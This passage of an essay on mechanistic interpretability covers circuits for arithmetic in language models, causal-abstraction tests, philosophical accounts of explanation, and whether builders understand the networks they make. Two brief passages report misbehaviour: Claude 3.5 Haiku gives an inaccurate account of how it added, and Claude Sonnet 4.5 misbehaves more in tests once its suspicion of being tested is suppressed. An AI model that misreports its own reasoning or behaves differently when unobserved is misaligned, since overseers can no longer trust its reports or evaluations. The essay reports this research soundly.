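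A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison included Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A weight that belongs to several circuits can do something different in each, which is one reason single weights in dense models are hard to explain.

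So some of the confusion in ordinary networks comes from how people train them, not from the world they learn about. A 16-fold difference in circuit size between models that predict text equally well is hard to reconcile with the argument from bulk. But the small circuits belong to simple behaviours, and a model made entirely of readable weights could still be a very long list. Because people use dense models rather than these sparse ones, the researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", mathematical maps between the internal activity of a sparse model and that of an existing dense one. An explanation found in the sparse model might then be testable on the dense one.

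### How language models add

Addition is a good test for large models because it has a known short algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such an algorithm in four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and tested each component by replacing its activity with its activity on a different problem. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe most fully, the components they identified accounted for 96 per cent of performance on problems the model could solve. In each of the 16 layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for any one operation.

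Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. The researchers could assign 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to types like these. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them slightly raise the score of 158, and their combined effect is usually enough to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

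It is a list of rules, far shorter than a table and far longer than a compact program such as the method children learn. About 500,000 additions of two whole numbers have a result of 1,000 or less, so 3,200 neurons come to one for about every 150 sums. The list fits neither side's view very well, because Cheng would not expect so many of the rules to be readable, and Soares's hand-written program would have to replace them with something tidier.

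To check that the rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy, which started at 95 per cent, fell by an average of 29 per cent on the problems to which that type applied, and by less on other problems. The researchers were less successful at explaining the model's mistakes. More rules applied to the problems it got wrong, contrary to their guess that it fails when too few apply. The only other difference they found was that the rules' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems.

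Two features of the study limit how far its findings generalise. People chose the types, and a neuron could count as an example of one if its activity overlapped 60 per cent with the expected pattern. These models also handle each number up to about 1,000 as a single unit, so they cannot easily line up digits in columns.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a more orderly process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that seem to stand for something, and traced how these affect one another. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the answer at about 92. The other uses only the last digits to work out that the answer ends in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within about five of the answer is enough to pick out 95.

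The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no visible sum. One example is a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960, where the model has to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is the best evidence so far for the claim that large programs rest on reusable parts, since the same part does the same job in written sums and in citations. The researchers do not yet know how the model detects that such a passage calls for addition.

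They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced that exchange too, and found the same two paths and no sign of the schoolbook method. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. This was one exchange with one model, but it shows that asking a model for its rules is not a reliable way to learn them.

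In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark give a third account, based on three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a circle with a straight axis, and proposed that the models add by rotation, as the modular addition network does. The accounts may be partly compatible, because a neuron that responds to even numbers could be picking out positions around a circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that these circular patterns exist but think they are one component among many. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

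### A formula for the mistakes

A study of longer sums has produced a more compact theory. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, 10,000 problems, each a sum of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to compute carries from columns it has not reached yet.

In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Wen and colleagues define the "carry potential" at the hundreds column as

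Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer begins with 6. Inside the model, activity changes smoothly as Φ changes. The researchers propose that the model works with an estimate, Φ + ε, where ε is random noise with a typical size σ, and then rounds down.

If so, mistakes should be off by one and should occur when Φ is close to a whole number. If σ were 0.05, for example, the estimate would pass 2 about a third of the time at Φ = 1.98, and the model would carry too much. At Φ = 1.5 it would almost never go wrong. The errors Wen and colleagues measured do cluster this way.

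A single formula with one adjustable number therefore predicts where a model with billions of weights is likely to fail. That comes close to Soares's second demonstration, although people already knew that models make off-by-one errors. But the formula is less complete than it looks, because ε stands for everything about the model's estimate that the theory leaves out. It is not really chance, since a network's calculation on a given input is essentially fixed.

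*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) explains similar failures with an even simpler rule, that models look only one column ahead to decide what to carry. When two numbers with random digits are added, the next column leaves the carry uncertain only if it adds up to 9, which happens 10 per cent of the time. With three numbers, totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 all leave it uncertain, and the figure rises to 20 per cent. This rule keeps only the first term of Φ in Wen and colleagues' formula. An experimenter could compare the two theories by holding the next column fixed and varying the columns after it. If Baeumel and colleagues are right, the model's choice of carry should not change.

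### What would count against each side

The argument from bulk would weaken if someone hand-wrote a program that was far smaller than a language model but matched it across a wide domain, such as translating between two languages on texts the programmers had never seen. It would also weaken if parts like the one for "6 plus 9" kept turning up in unrelated tasks, so that researchers found fewer and fewer new parts as they studied more of a model's behaviour. Another account of addition would not weaken it, because the commenter who defended bulk accepts that researchers can explain single phenomena.

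No single failure can refute people who expect a compact algorithm, because they can always say that nobody has looked in the right way yet. But their position should lose support if researchers still can't find one in ARC's 432-parameter network after several more years of work with better tools, since that network has almost nothing to store. It should also lose support if each new behaviour turns out to need its own set of parts.

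Researchers could compare both expectations by plotting the share of the model's behaviour that a description reproduces against the description's length. The curve should rise steeply and then flatten if there is a compact algorithm, but keep climbing slowly if the commenter is right, as each added rule covers a few more cases. For short arithmetic problems in Llama3-8B, the curve flattens early, at about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in the relevant layers. The commenter would expect a much slower climb for ordinary conversation, which depends far more on particular facts.

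## Understanding as causal explanation

A person may know what changing part of a network would do without being able to write a program that does what the network does. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this kind of knowledge. In his view, explaining an outcome means knowing how it would have been different if something else had been different.

The theory starts from a definition of cause set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023). One variable, C, causes another, E, if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a deliberate change to C that can affect E only through C. The standard example is a randomised drug trial. Chance determines who gets the drug, so the patients who take it should not differ systematically from the others in any other way that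 affects recovery.

To explain why E has the value it does, a person needs a true generalisation linking E to C, the actual value of C, and correct answers about what E would have been at other values of C. Hooke's law for a spring is a simple generalisation of this kind:

F = −kX

Here X is how far the spring is stretched, k is its stiffness and F is the force with which it pulls back. Someone who knows the law can explain why a spring pulls with 20 newtons, and that it would have pulled with 40 if stretched twice as far. But the law fails if the spring is stretched until it breaks. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant over the range of interventions for which it holds, and some generalisations have a much wider range than others.

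Requiring answers about other values excludes irrelevant facts. Suppose a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. "Nobody who takes these pills as directed becomes pregnant" may predict this correctly, but the pills do not explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

The same mistake is easy to make with networks. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears in a chess network whenever its queen is under threat. If the network plays the same moves after she erases the pattern, the pattern doesn't explain the moves. The limits on Hooke's law also have a counterpart in networks. Setting part of a network to zero can put the rest into a state that no real input produces, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

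### Naming the parts and how they fit together

A drug trial can show that a drug cures a disease without showing how. For this reason, Carl Craver and other philosophers known as mechanists want an explanation to describe a system's parts, what each does and how they are organised, as well as how an input relates to an output. To explain a nerve impulse, for example, a biologist would describe the cell membrane, its channels, the charged particles on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

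Mechanists disagree with their critics about how much detail a causal explanation needs. The model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 gave ion channels a role but didn't identify the molecules that open and close them. Craver calls the model a "mechanism sketch" because of this gap. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

Trained networks are a good example of the critics' point. With a record of every arithmetic step from an input to an output, a researcher can answer what-if questions by changing any number and recomputing the rest, but she learns no more from the record than she would from an endgame table. Causal explanation therefore needs some limit on detail, just as symbolic enumeration does.

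The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes removing from a causal explanation every detail that makes no difference to the outcome being explained. The exact path of a rock affects how a window shatters, but usually not whether it does. Similarly, thousands of weights may affect whether a chess network gives a move a probability of 0.73 or 0.74, while far fewer may affect which move it prefers. So a researcher has to say what she wants to explain before she can tell which parts of the network are relevant.

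### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts these ideas to trained networks. It defines mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by their internal parts, as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. A language model produces probabilities for the next piece of text, but a chatbot also includes software that picks from these probabilities, runs searches or passes text between several models, so explaining the network may leave much of the chatbot's behaviour unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limit of the field, and say that researchers could in principle study whole systems in the same way.

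An "ontic" explanation refers to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation goes step by step from cause to effect, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. It is harder to tell whether a feature inside a network exists, because researchers infer features from patterns of activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument philosophers use to defend the reality of electrons. If an explanation correctly predicted a network's activity at every layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth.

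A causal-mechanistic explanation must give an unbroken chain from cause to effect. "The rod got longer because metals expand when heated" does not qualify, because it cites a general law instead of describing the mechanism, which is that heating makes the atoms vibrate more and so increases the average distance between them. The condition also excludes correlations and explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood."

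An explanation is falsifiable, in the usual sense that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, if an observation could show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the term separately. The claim that part of a network "helps with reasoning" fails this condition because it predicts nothing definite, but the claim that deleting the part will make the network confuse answers that are 8 apart meets it.

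Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to match the network's own steps, so that the explanation's intermediate values correspond to the activity at each layer. The one-line program for addition modulo 113 gives the same answers as the trained network but doesn't meet this requirement. They say the trigonometric account of that network may meet it.

### Studying networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that researchers look for such explanations by studying complex networks as life scientists study organisms. Nobody designed the working parts of either, so researchers have to discover what those parts are. Kästner and Crook contrast this approach with tools for answering one narrow question at a time, such as which features of a photograph most influenced its classification.

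One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the label would show that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding made it easy to see why labels mislead CLIP and to predict that other labels would too.

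Life scientists break a function down into smaller ones, work out which part performs each, and then try to put the system back together. Chris Olah and colleagues did all of this for InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that seemed to detect curves and followed their connections back through earlier layers. They also showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills, which ruled out the possibility that the neurons were detecting particular curved objects.

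The circuit they traced spans five layers and has about 50,000 weights, yet they could describe it in a few sentences. Small edge detectors combine into detectors for short lines, and these combine into detectors for longer lines and rough curves. Those feed the curve detectors. One of the researchers then built a circuit with the same structure, setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably not have produced such a close match.

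Curve detection is a favourable case, since people already had the concept of a curve and could recognise it in the neurons' responses. Other parts of a network may track something nobody has a word for. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things. They also don't worry much about the number of weights, because patterns recur. InceptionV1, for example, has copies of the same detector for different orientations. Researchers also have much better access to a network than biologists have to an organism. Kästner and Crook think people can only find out how easily a given network divides into parts by trying to divide it.

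### Testing an algorithm by swapping its parts

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a general way to test whether a network uses a particular algorithm. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher suspects that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. She tests this as follows:

1. She writes the suspected algorithm as a small causal model with two steps, S = x + y and output = S + z.
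2. She picks a group of neurons, L, that might carry S.
3. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity of L. If she is right, L now carries 9.
4. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6. Partway through, she replaces the activity of L with the recording and lets the network finish.
5. She compares the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

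Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. If the network's output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, and a similar test works for the part that carries z, then the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols, for all inputs a and b,

C(a, with S taken from b) = N(a, with L taken from b)

where C is the small causal model and N is the network.

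One swap is not enough to show that L carries x + y, even if it gives 12. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the matching number in (1, 2, 3), so the output would also be 12 if L carried x + z or y + z. A swap using a run on (4, 7, 9) gives a different output for each possibility, as the table shows.

| What L carries | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 7, 9) |
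|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

Even an output of 14 doesn't prove that the network has already added x and y. L might hold the two numbers separately for a later part to add, and swapping both would also produce 14. To check, the researcher can look for a smaller part of L that carries x alone.

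*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this kind of test to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, after further training on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the study compared five hypotheses: that the model had added none of the numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. It also allowed different hypotheses for different inputs, since the model may not compute every sum the same way.

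Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tiny example in which a network computes the logical "and" of its inputs. Its ordinary outputs were all correct, but its interchange intervention accuracy was 81.25 per cent, which showed that it wasn't following the proposed algorithm. After one training step that rewarded it for behaving correctly under swaps, the accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

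Swaps also avoid a weakness of probing, in which researchers train a small program to read information from a network's activity. A probe may succeed even if the network never uses the information. In the adding network, activity in L could be correlated with z even if the network uses L only for x + y. A swap would show this, because changing L would not change z's contribution to the output.

Geiger and colleagues applied their method to networks that judge how two sentences are related. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, an early language model, got 88 per cent of these problems right, and its internal steps partly matched a logical procedure that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older kind of network got 46 per cent right and showed no such match.

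### The microprocessor test

An investigator can learn true things from interventions and still not understand the system. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They analysed a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip used in several early home computers, as though it were a brain. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, so Jonas and Kording could check their results.

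The chip has 3,510 transistors, and its "behaviours" were three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of nearly half the transistors made no difference to whether the games started, disabling any one of a similar number stopped all three, and the remaining few hundred each mattered for only one or two games.

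Calling some of the chip's transistors "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, and a game depends on a transistor only if it needs that job done. Other methods also gave misleading clues. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, though their job had nothing to do with brightness.

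"Donkey Kong would not start without this transistor" is a true answer to a what-if question, so the transistor meets Woodward's minimum condition for a cause. But that answer doesn't let us predict what would happen with a fourth game or explain how the chip runs any game, which is a good reason to add the mechanists' requirement that an explanation describe the parts and their organisation. For the chip, that means describing the registers that hold numbers, the circuit that does arithmetic and the way instructions control both.

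Interchange interventions could confirm such a description. Someone who suspected that certain wires carried a stored number could predict the effect of replacing that number with one from another program, then make the replacement and check. But she would need the idea of a stored number before she could run the test.

### When too many explanations pass

A harder problem for causal explanation is that several incompatible accounts of the same network can pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were so small that the researchers could check every candidate explanation.

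A programmer can write exclusive or as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both versions give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, yet Méloux and colleagues found that interventions often don't show which one a network uses. Several algorithms could fit the same network, each with its own mapping onto the network's activity, and one algorithm could fit in several places. When they instead began by isolating a circuit that reproduced the behaviour, they found many such circuits and many ways to interpret each.

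This weakens the argument from miracles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use that argument to conclude that a network has a single correct explanation in terms of its own learned structure, and that researchers' explanations are probably close to it if they predict well. But if many incompatible explanations predict well, predictive success isn't much of a guide to which one is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that they require a match at every layer, which fewer explanations would achieve. Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter tests, but ask whether an explanation must be unique or only needs to let people predict and control the network.

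Denis Sutter and colleagues prove a more extreme result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). If researchers may use any mapping between an algorithm and a network, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity at every layer, and that the later layers can produce any output if they receive suitable activity.

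The adding network shows why this might be true. Suppose that a layer stores x, y and z separately, and a researcher wants to prove that it has already computed x + z. A sufficiently powerful mapping can read all three numbers, add x and z itself, and present the sum as if it had been in the layer. When she changes the supposed value of x + z, the mapping can find some layer activity that makes the later layers produce the predicted output. She would get a perfect score even though the layer had not computed x + z.

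Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They gave language models sentences like "After Ben and Ruth had lunch, Ben gave the bill to", where the right continuation is "Ruth". The models had random weights and so couldn't do the task, but interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100 per cent when the mapping was flexible enough.

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem about computation in 1988, when he argued that with a suitable mapping even a rock runs every simple program. David Chalmers replied that the rock would also have to behave as the program specifies if its states had been different. Interchange interventions test exactly this in a network, but Sutter and colleagues' result shows that the test is too weak if nothing limits the mapping.

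The usual reply is to restrict the mapping. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year, allows only linear mappings. If a layer's activity is a list of d numbers, the method searches for k directions in the space of all such lists and swaps only the part of the activity that lies along them:

new activity = h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

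Here h is the activity on the original input, h′ is the activity on the other input, and the k columns of R are the directions. The method adjusts R so that swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. A mapping like this can select information that is already in the layer, but it has little capacity to compute anything new.

Sutter and colleagues accept that linear mappings are more informative, but point out that restricting tests to them assumes that networks store information along straight directions. Where that is false, a linear test could miss an algorithm that the network uses. If researchers relax the restriction, they have no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow.

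To make it harder for a mapping to pass by performing the network's computation itself, researchers can train the mapping on some inputs and test it on others. They can also run the same procedure on a network with random weights. A high score means little if the random network gets one too. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard (2025), who defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to perform a computation, also emphasise generalisation and prediction. Even with these checks, more than one explanation may pass.

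### What causal methods have found in large models

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They asked it whether a price lay between two limits. Their swaps supported an algorithm with two true-or-false steps, one checking the price against the lower limit and the other against the upper limit. The researchers had to propose this algorithm before they could test it.

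Other methods look for the parts first. The Anthropic researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also had it name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step rather than associating Dallas directly with Austin.

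Results like this don't come reliably. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. The researchers traced the features in a more readable substitute that copies the model's behaviour imperfectly, so they had to intervene on the original model to confirm what they found.

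In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave one of the more complete causal accounts. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. This is difficult because the model receives text in chunks of varying length and has to calculate how many characters they contain. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position along a curve. Some of its components compare this position with the line width to estimate how much room is left, and the model then combines the estimate with the length of the next word.

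Changing the activity that carries the count changed where the model expected the line to end. The researchers also used their account to design misleading inputs. Certain characters, such as a pair of @ signs, could interfere with the components that do the counting and so disrupt the model's prediction of a line break. Soares demands that people foresee strange failures by understanding a system, and the researchers did something similar for a very narrow skill.

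The curve also matters to the dispute about mappings. It bends through several dimensions, so no single direction captures the count, but a linear method can find the small subspace that contains the curve. Restricting mappings to linear ones may therefore be less limiting than it sounds, if researchers look for enough directions at once.

Intervening on a model can be informative even when nobody knows the steps it follows. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. They learned something about what the model might do if it didn't suspect a test, but they didn't have an algorithm for how it detects tests or chooses its response.

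### From causes to a program

A complete causal explanation at the algorithmic level could be written as a program. It would list every variable the network uses and how each depends on earlier ones. Writing those dependencies in order gives steps a computer can run, such as S = x + y followed by output = S + z. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be detailed enough for this. The hand-built curve circuit is an example for part of a network. Olah and colleagues could set its weights only because they had worked out what caused what.

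The program might still be too long for a person to follow, as the commenter who defended bulk would expect, and it would then fail symbolic enumeration. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes whether an explanation is true from whether people can use it, and warns that preferring simplicity could lead scientists away from a true but complicated explanation. On this view, an explanation's length limits how much one person can understand but does not make it false.

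Conversely, a person can write a short program for what a network does, such as the one-line program for modular addition, without having a causal explanation of the network. To learn whether the program's steps match the network's own, she has to test it by intervening on the network.

Most causal explanations of large models are partial, but a partial explanation can be useful without yielding a program. The researchers who swapped Texas for California could not write down how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a state's capital, but they could predict how its answer would change if it represented a different state internally.

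## Whether making a thing means knowing it, or owing an explanation of it

The researchers who swapped Texas for California were studying a model that their own company had built. Gyges remarks that this is odd, because people usually reverse engineer a machine when somebody else made it and won't tell them how. The builders of neural networks reverse engineer their own machines, even though they know exactly how they made them.

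Someone who finds this odd may think that the builders must already know how the network works because they made it, an idea philosophers call maker's knowledge. Or she may think that they ought to know, and that a manufacturer can't be excused for ignorance we would excuse in an astronomer. The two thoughts are hard to reconcile, because if the builders already know how the network works, nobody can blame them for failing to find out.

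### Hobbes's circle

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that makers know what they make. You can't tell just by looking whether a figure that looks like a circle is exactly one. But if you know that someone drew it by fixing one end of a rod and swinging the other round, you know every point on the line is the same distance from the centre, because the rod didn't change length.

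Hobbes generalised this in a passage that Intellectual Mathematics' *Maker's knowledge* quotes. He argued that people can prove things about whatever they construct, because they are only working out the consequences of their own operations. He included geometry and also political philosophy, because "we make the commonwealth ourselves". He excluded physics because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes' Philosophy of Science* explains, he thought that people who study natural bodies have to reason backwards from effects, and so can learn only what the causes might be.

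Giambattista Vico, a philosopher from Naples, put the idea more strongly in 1710, when he wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable. He held that God fully knows nature because God made it, while people fully know only what they make themselves, such as mathematics. In *Vico y Hobbes*, Bermudo doubts that Vico knew Hobbes's work closely, but finds that both men gave the study of society the same standing as mathematics and reduced natural science to hypothesis.

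In one sense, the builder of a network passes Hobbes's test. She knows which operations produced it, and the final weights follow from the code, the data and the random starting point, much as the circle follows from the rod. But she can deduce those weights only by running the training again, which gives her a second copy of the network and no new insight. The rod explains why the figure is round, whereas the learning rule explains why the network makes few errors on its training examples but not how it avoids them. She also didn't make most of those examples, which contain much of what the network learns.

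Hobbes's commonwealth raises a similar difficulty, because people make laws, prices and languages without foreseeing how they will turn out. Vico himself observed that the founders of institutions had often been pursuing other ends. Maker's knowledge is plausible for a clockmaker who chooses every wheel, but much less plausible for a crowd that wears a path across a field.

A network falls between the clock and the path. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers whose builders adjust it until it gives off the right exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it has also learned to drive. Although they built every cog, they would still have to find out which ones steer.

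### The case that builders already understand

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel reject this view in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They think it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply anything like mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to a system that engineers designed. The builders know the network's structure, its purpose, and which mathematical function it is meant to approximate.

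Guest and colleagues also don't accept that surprising behaviour shows a lack of understanding. Physicists understand the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, even though a tiny difference in how it starts soon leads to a completely different path. Its equations are well known. Guest and colleagues say that all computational systems, including databases, behave in ways that people cannot predict or control. They are right that unpredictability alone doesn't show whether experts understand a system.

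Guest and colleagues next consider a single unit of a network, which does essentially the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Statisticians understand logistic regression, so they ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of units. They accept that people do not understand the data that a network stores in compressed form. But on their view, the builder is like a librarian who knows the building but hasn't read all the books.

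They also argue that so many people disagree with them because "understanding" has no technical meaning in these discussions, which makes it easy to use the word in a story that sells AI by making it seem mysterious.

In a related argument in Communications of the ACM in 2023, Robin Hill, who teaches computer science and philosophy, concluded that deep learning is a "white box" whose results we can't force into familiar concepts. People look inside a network that recognises dogs, find no unit for a wet nose or fur, and declare it a mystery. Hill asks why they expected such units, since people themselves may recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of the head instead. Hill adds that Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find those in a network.

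This is a good reason not to expect a network to use our concepts, but it doesn't show that there is nothing more to find. Nanda and colleagues found a network that adds by rotating points on a circle, a method hardly anyone uses.

### One unit and three

kripken answers the argument from single units with a result from computer science, that a group of units can compute things that no single unit can. The simplest example is "exclusive or", one of the functions that Méloux and colleagues trained their tiny networks to compute. Call its two inputs A and B, and write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single unit answers "yes" when

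w₁A + w₂B + b > 0

where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and b is a fixed number. To compute exclusive or, it would have to meet four conditions:

- b ≤ 0, so that it answers "no" when both inputs are false.
- w₁ + b > 0, so that it answers "yes" when only A is true.
- w₂ + b > 0, so that it answers "yes" when only B is true.
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that it answers "no" when both are true.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is not positive, −b is at least zero, and w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work.

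Three units can do it in more than one way. In the table, each unit outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the third unit's output is the answer.

| Procedure | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, but not both | A + B > 0.5 | A + B > 1.5 | unit 1 − unit 2 > 0.5 |
| A without B, or B without A | A − B > 0.5 | B − A > 0.5 | unit 1 + unit 2 > 0.5 |

The two networks have the same kind of unit, the same connections and the same task, so a builder could know everything on Guest and colleagues' list and still not know which procedure her network follows. The procedures differ because training gave the networks different weights. She can work out the procedure of a three-unit network in a minute by reading its weights, but she can't work it out that way for a network with billions of units.

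kripken makes a similar point about physics. Understanding how one billiard ball moves is enough, in a way, to understand a game of pool. But physicists learned a great deal more when they developed statistical mechanics, which describes how very large numbers of particles behave together. They can explain temperature this way, for example, although no single particle has a temperature. So people can know the equations for a system's parts and still have important things to learn about the whole.

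Large enough networks, run in a loop, can in principle carry out any algorithm that a computer can. But as kripken notes, nobody knows whether training searches that whole range. The result shows the range of algorithms a network might contain, but it doesn't show that any particular network contains a clever one.

### Whether a network only stores data

Kripken quotes Guest and colleagues as holding that networks and databases "exclusively house data", and that networks can provide only correlations. If they are right, a network would contain no procedure for its builder to miss.

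kripken replies that a network has to compress its data somehow, and that any method of compression is itself an algorithm. The writer Ted Chiang gives the example of a file containing a million worked sums. Probably the best way to shrink it is to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would also do sums that were never in the file. kripken adds that the user of a database can learn the language in which she queries it, because people designed that language separately from the data. In a network, training produces the method of looking things up along with whatever the network stores.

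The network that adds modulo 113 is a counterexample to the claim that networks only store data. It correctly adds nearly all the pairs that its builders left out of training, whereas a database can't return an entry that nobody put into it. A language model stores many facts, so the comparison with a database fits it better, but researchers have to find out how much of its behaviour comes from storage and how much from procedure.

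### How much of the dispute is about a word

kripken doesn't think that Guest and colleagues define "understanding" wrongly, only that scientists also use it in other legitimate ways. One way to see how much depends on the definition is to avoid the word. Suppose someone asks the builder of a chess network whether it can see a threat that is four moves away. Presumably both sides would accept that she has to test the network or look inside it. They also agree on its equations, its objective and how hard it is to predict. Whether to say that she understands the network before she has done the test is then mostly a choice of words.

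But they still disagree about whether networks do more than store data and provide correlations, and no definition will settle that. They also disagree about whether finding the procedure adds anything important to what the builder already knows. Guest and colleagues have a good reason to care about the word, because companies benefit when their products seem mysterious. That motive doesn't make a company's claim of ignorance false, though, and the chess question is a fair way to check it.

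### What a developer thinks makers owe

If builders don't automatically know how their networks work, we can ask whether they ought to find out. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says the surprising thing about this research is that it studies phenomena we have "in a literal sense, created", but that surprise doesn't oblige builders to explain them.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes closer to asserting that people who make a thing owe an explanation of it. He calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He points out that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because someone programmed it to, but nobody can say precisely why a language model chooses one word over another when it summarises a financial document. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to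 be totally ignorant of how very powerful and autonomous systems work, and says that we "deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform our lives.

Amodei's reasons mostly concern how capable these systems may become. Someone who thinks that makers owe more explanation than observers could appeal to several other premises:

- The maker of a network can read every weight and repeat every experiment.
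- The maker is responsible for what the network does.
- The maker could have chosen not to build it.
- The network has no long record of use.
- Its owners can run many identical copies, so one flaw may appear everywhere at once.

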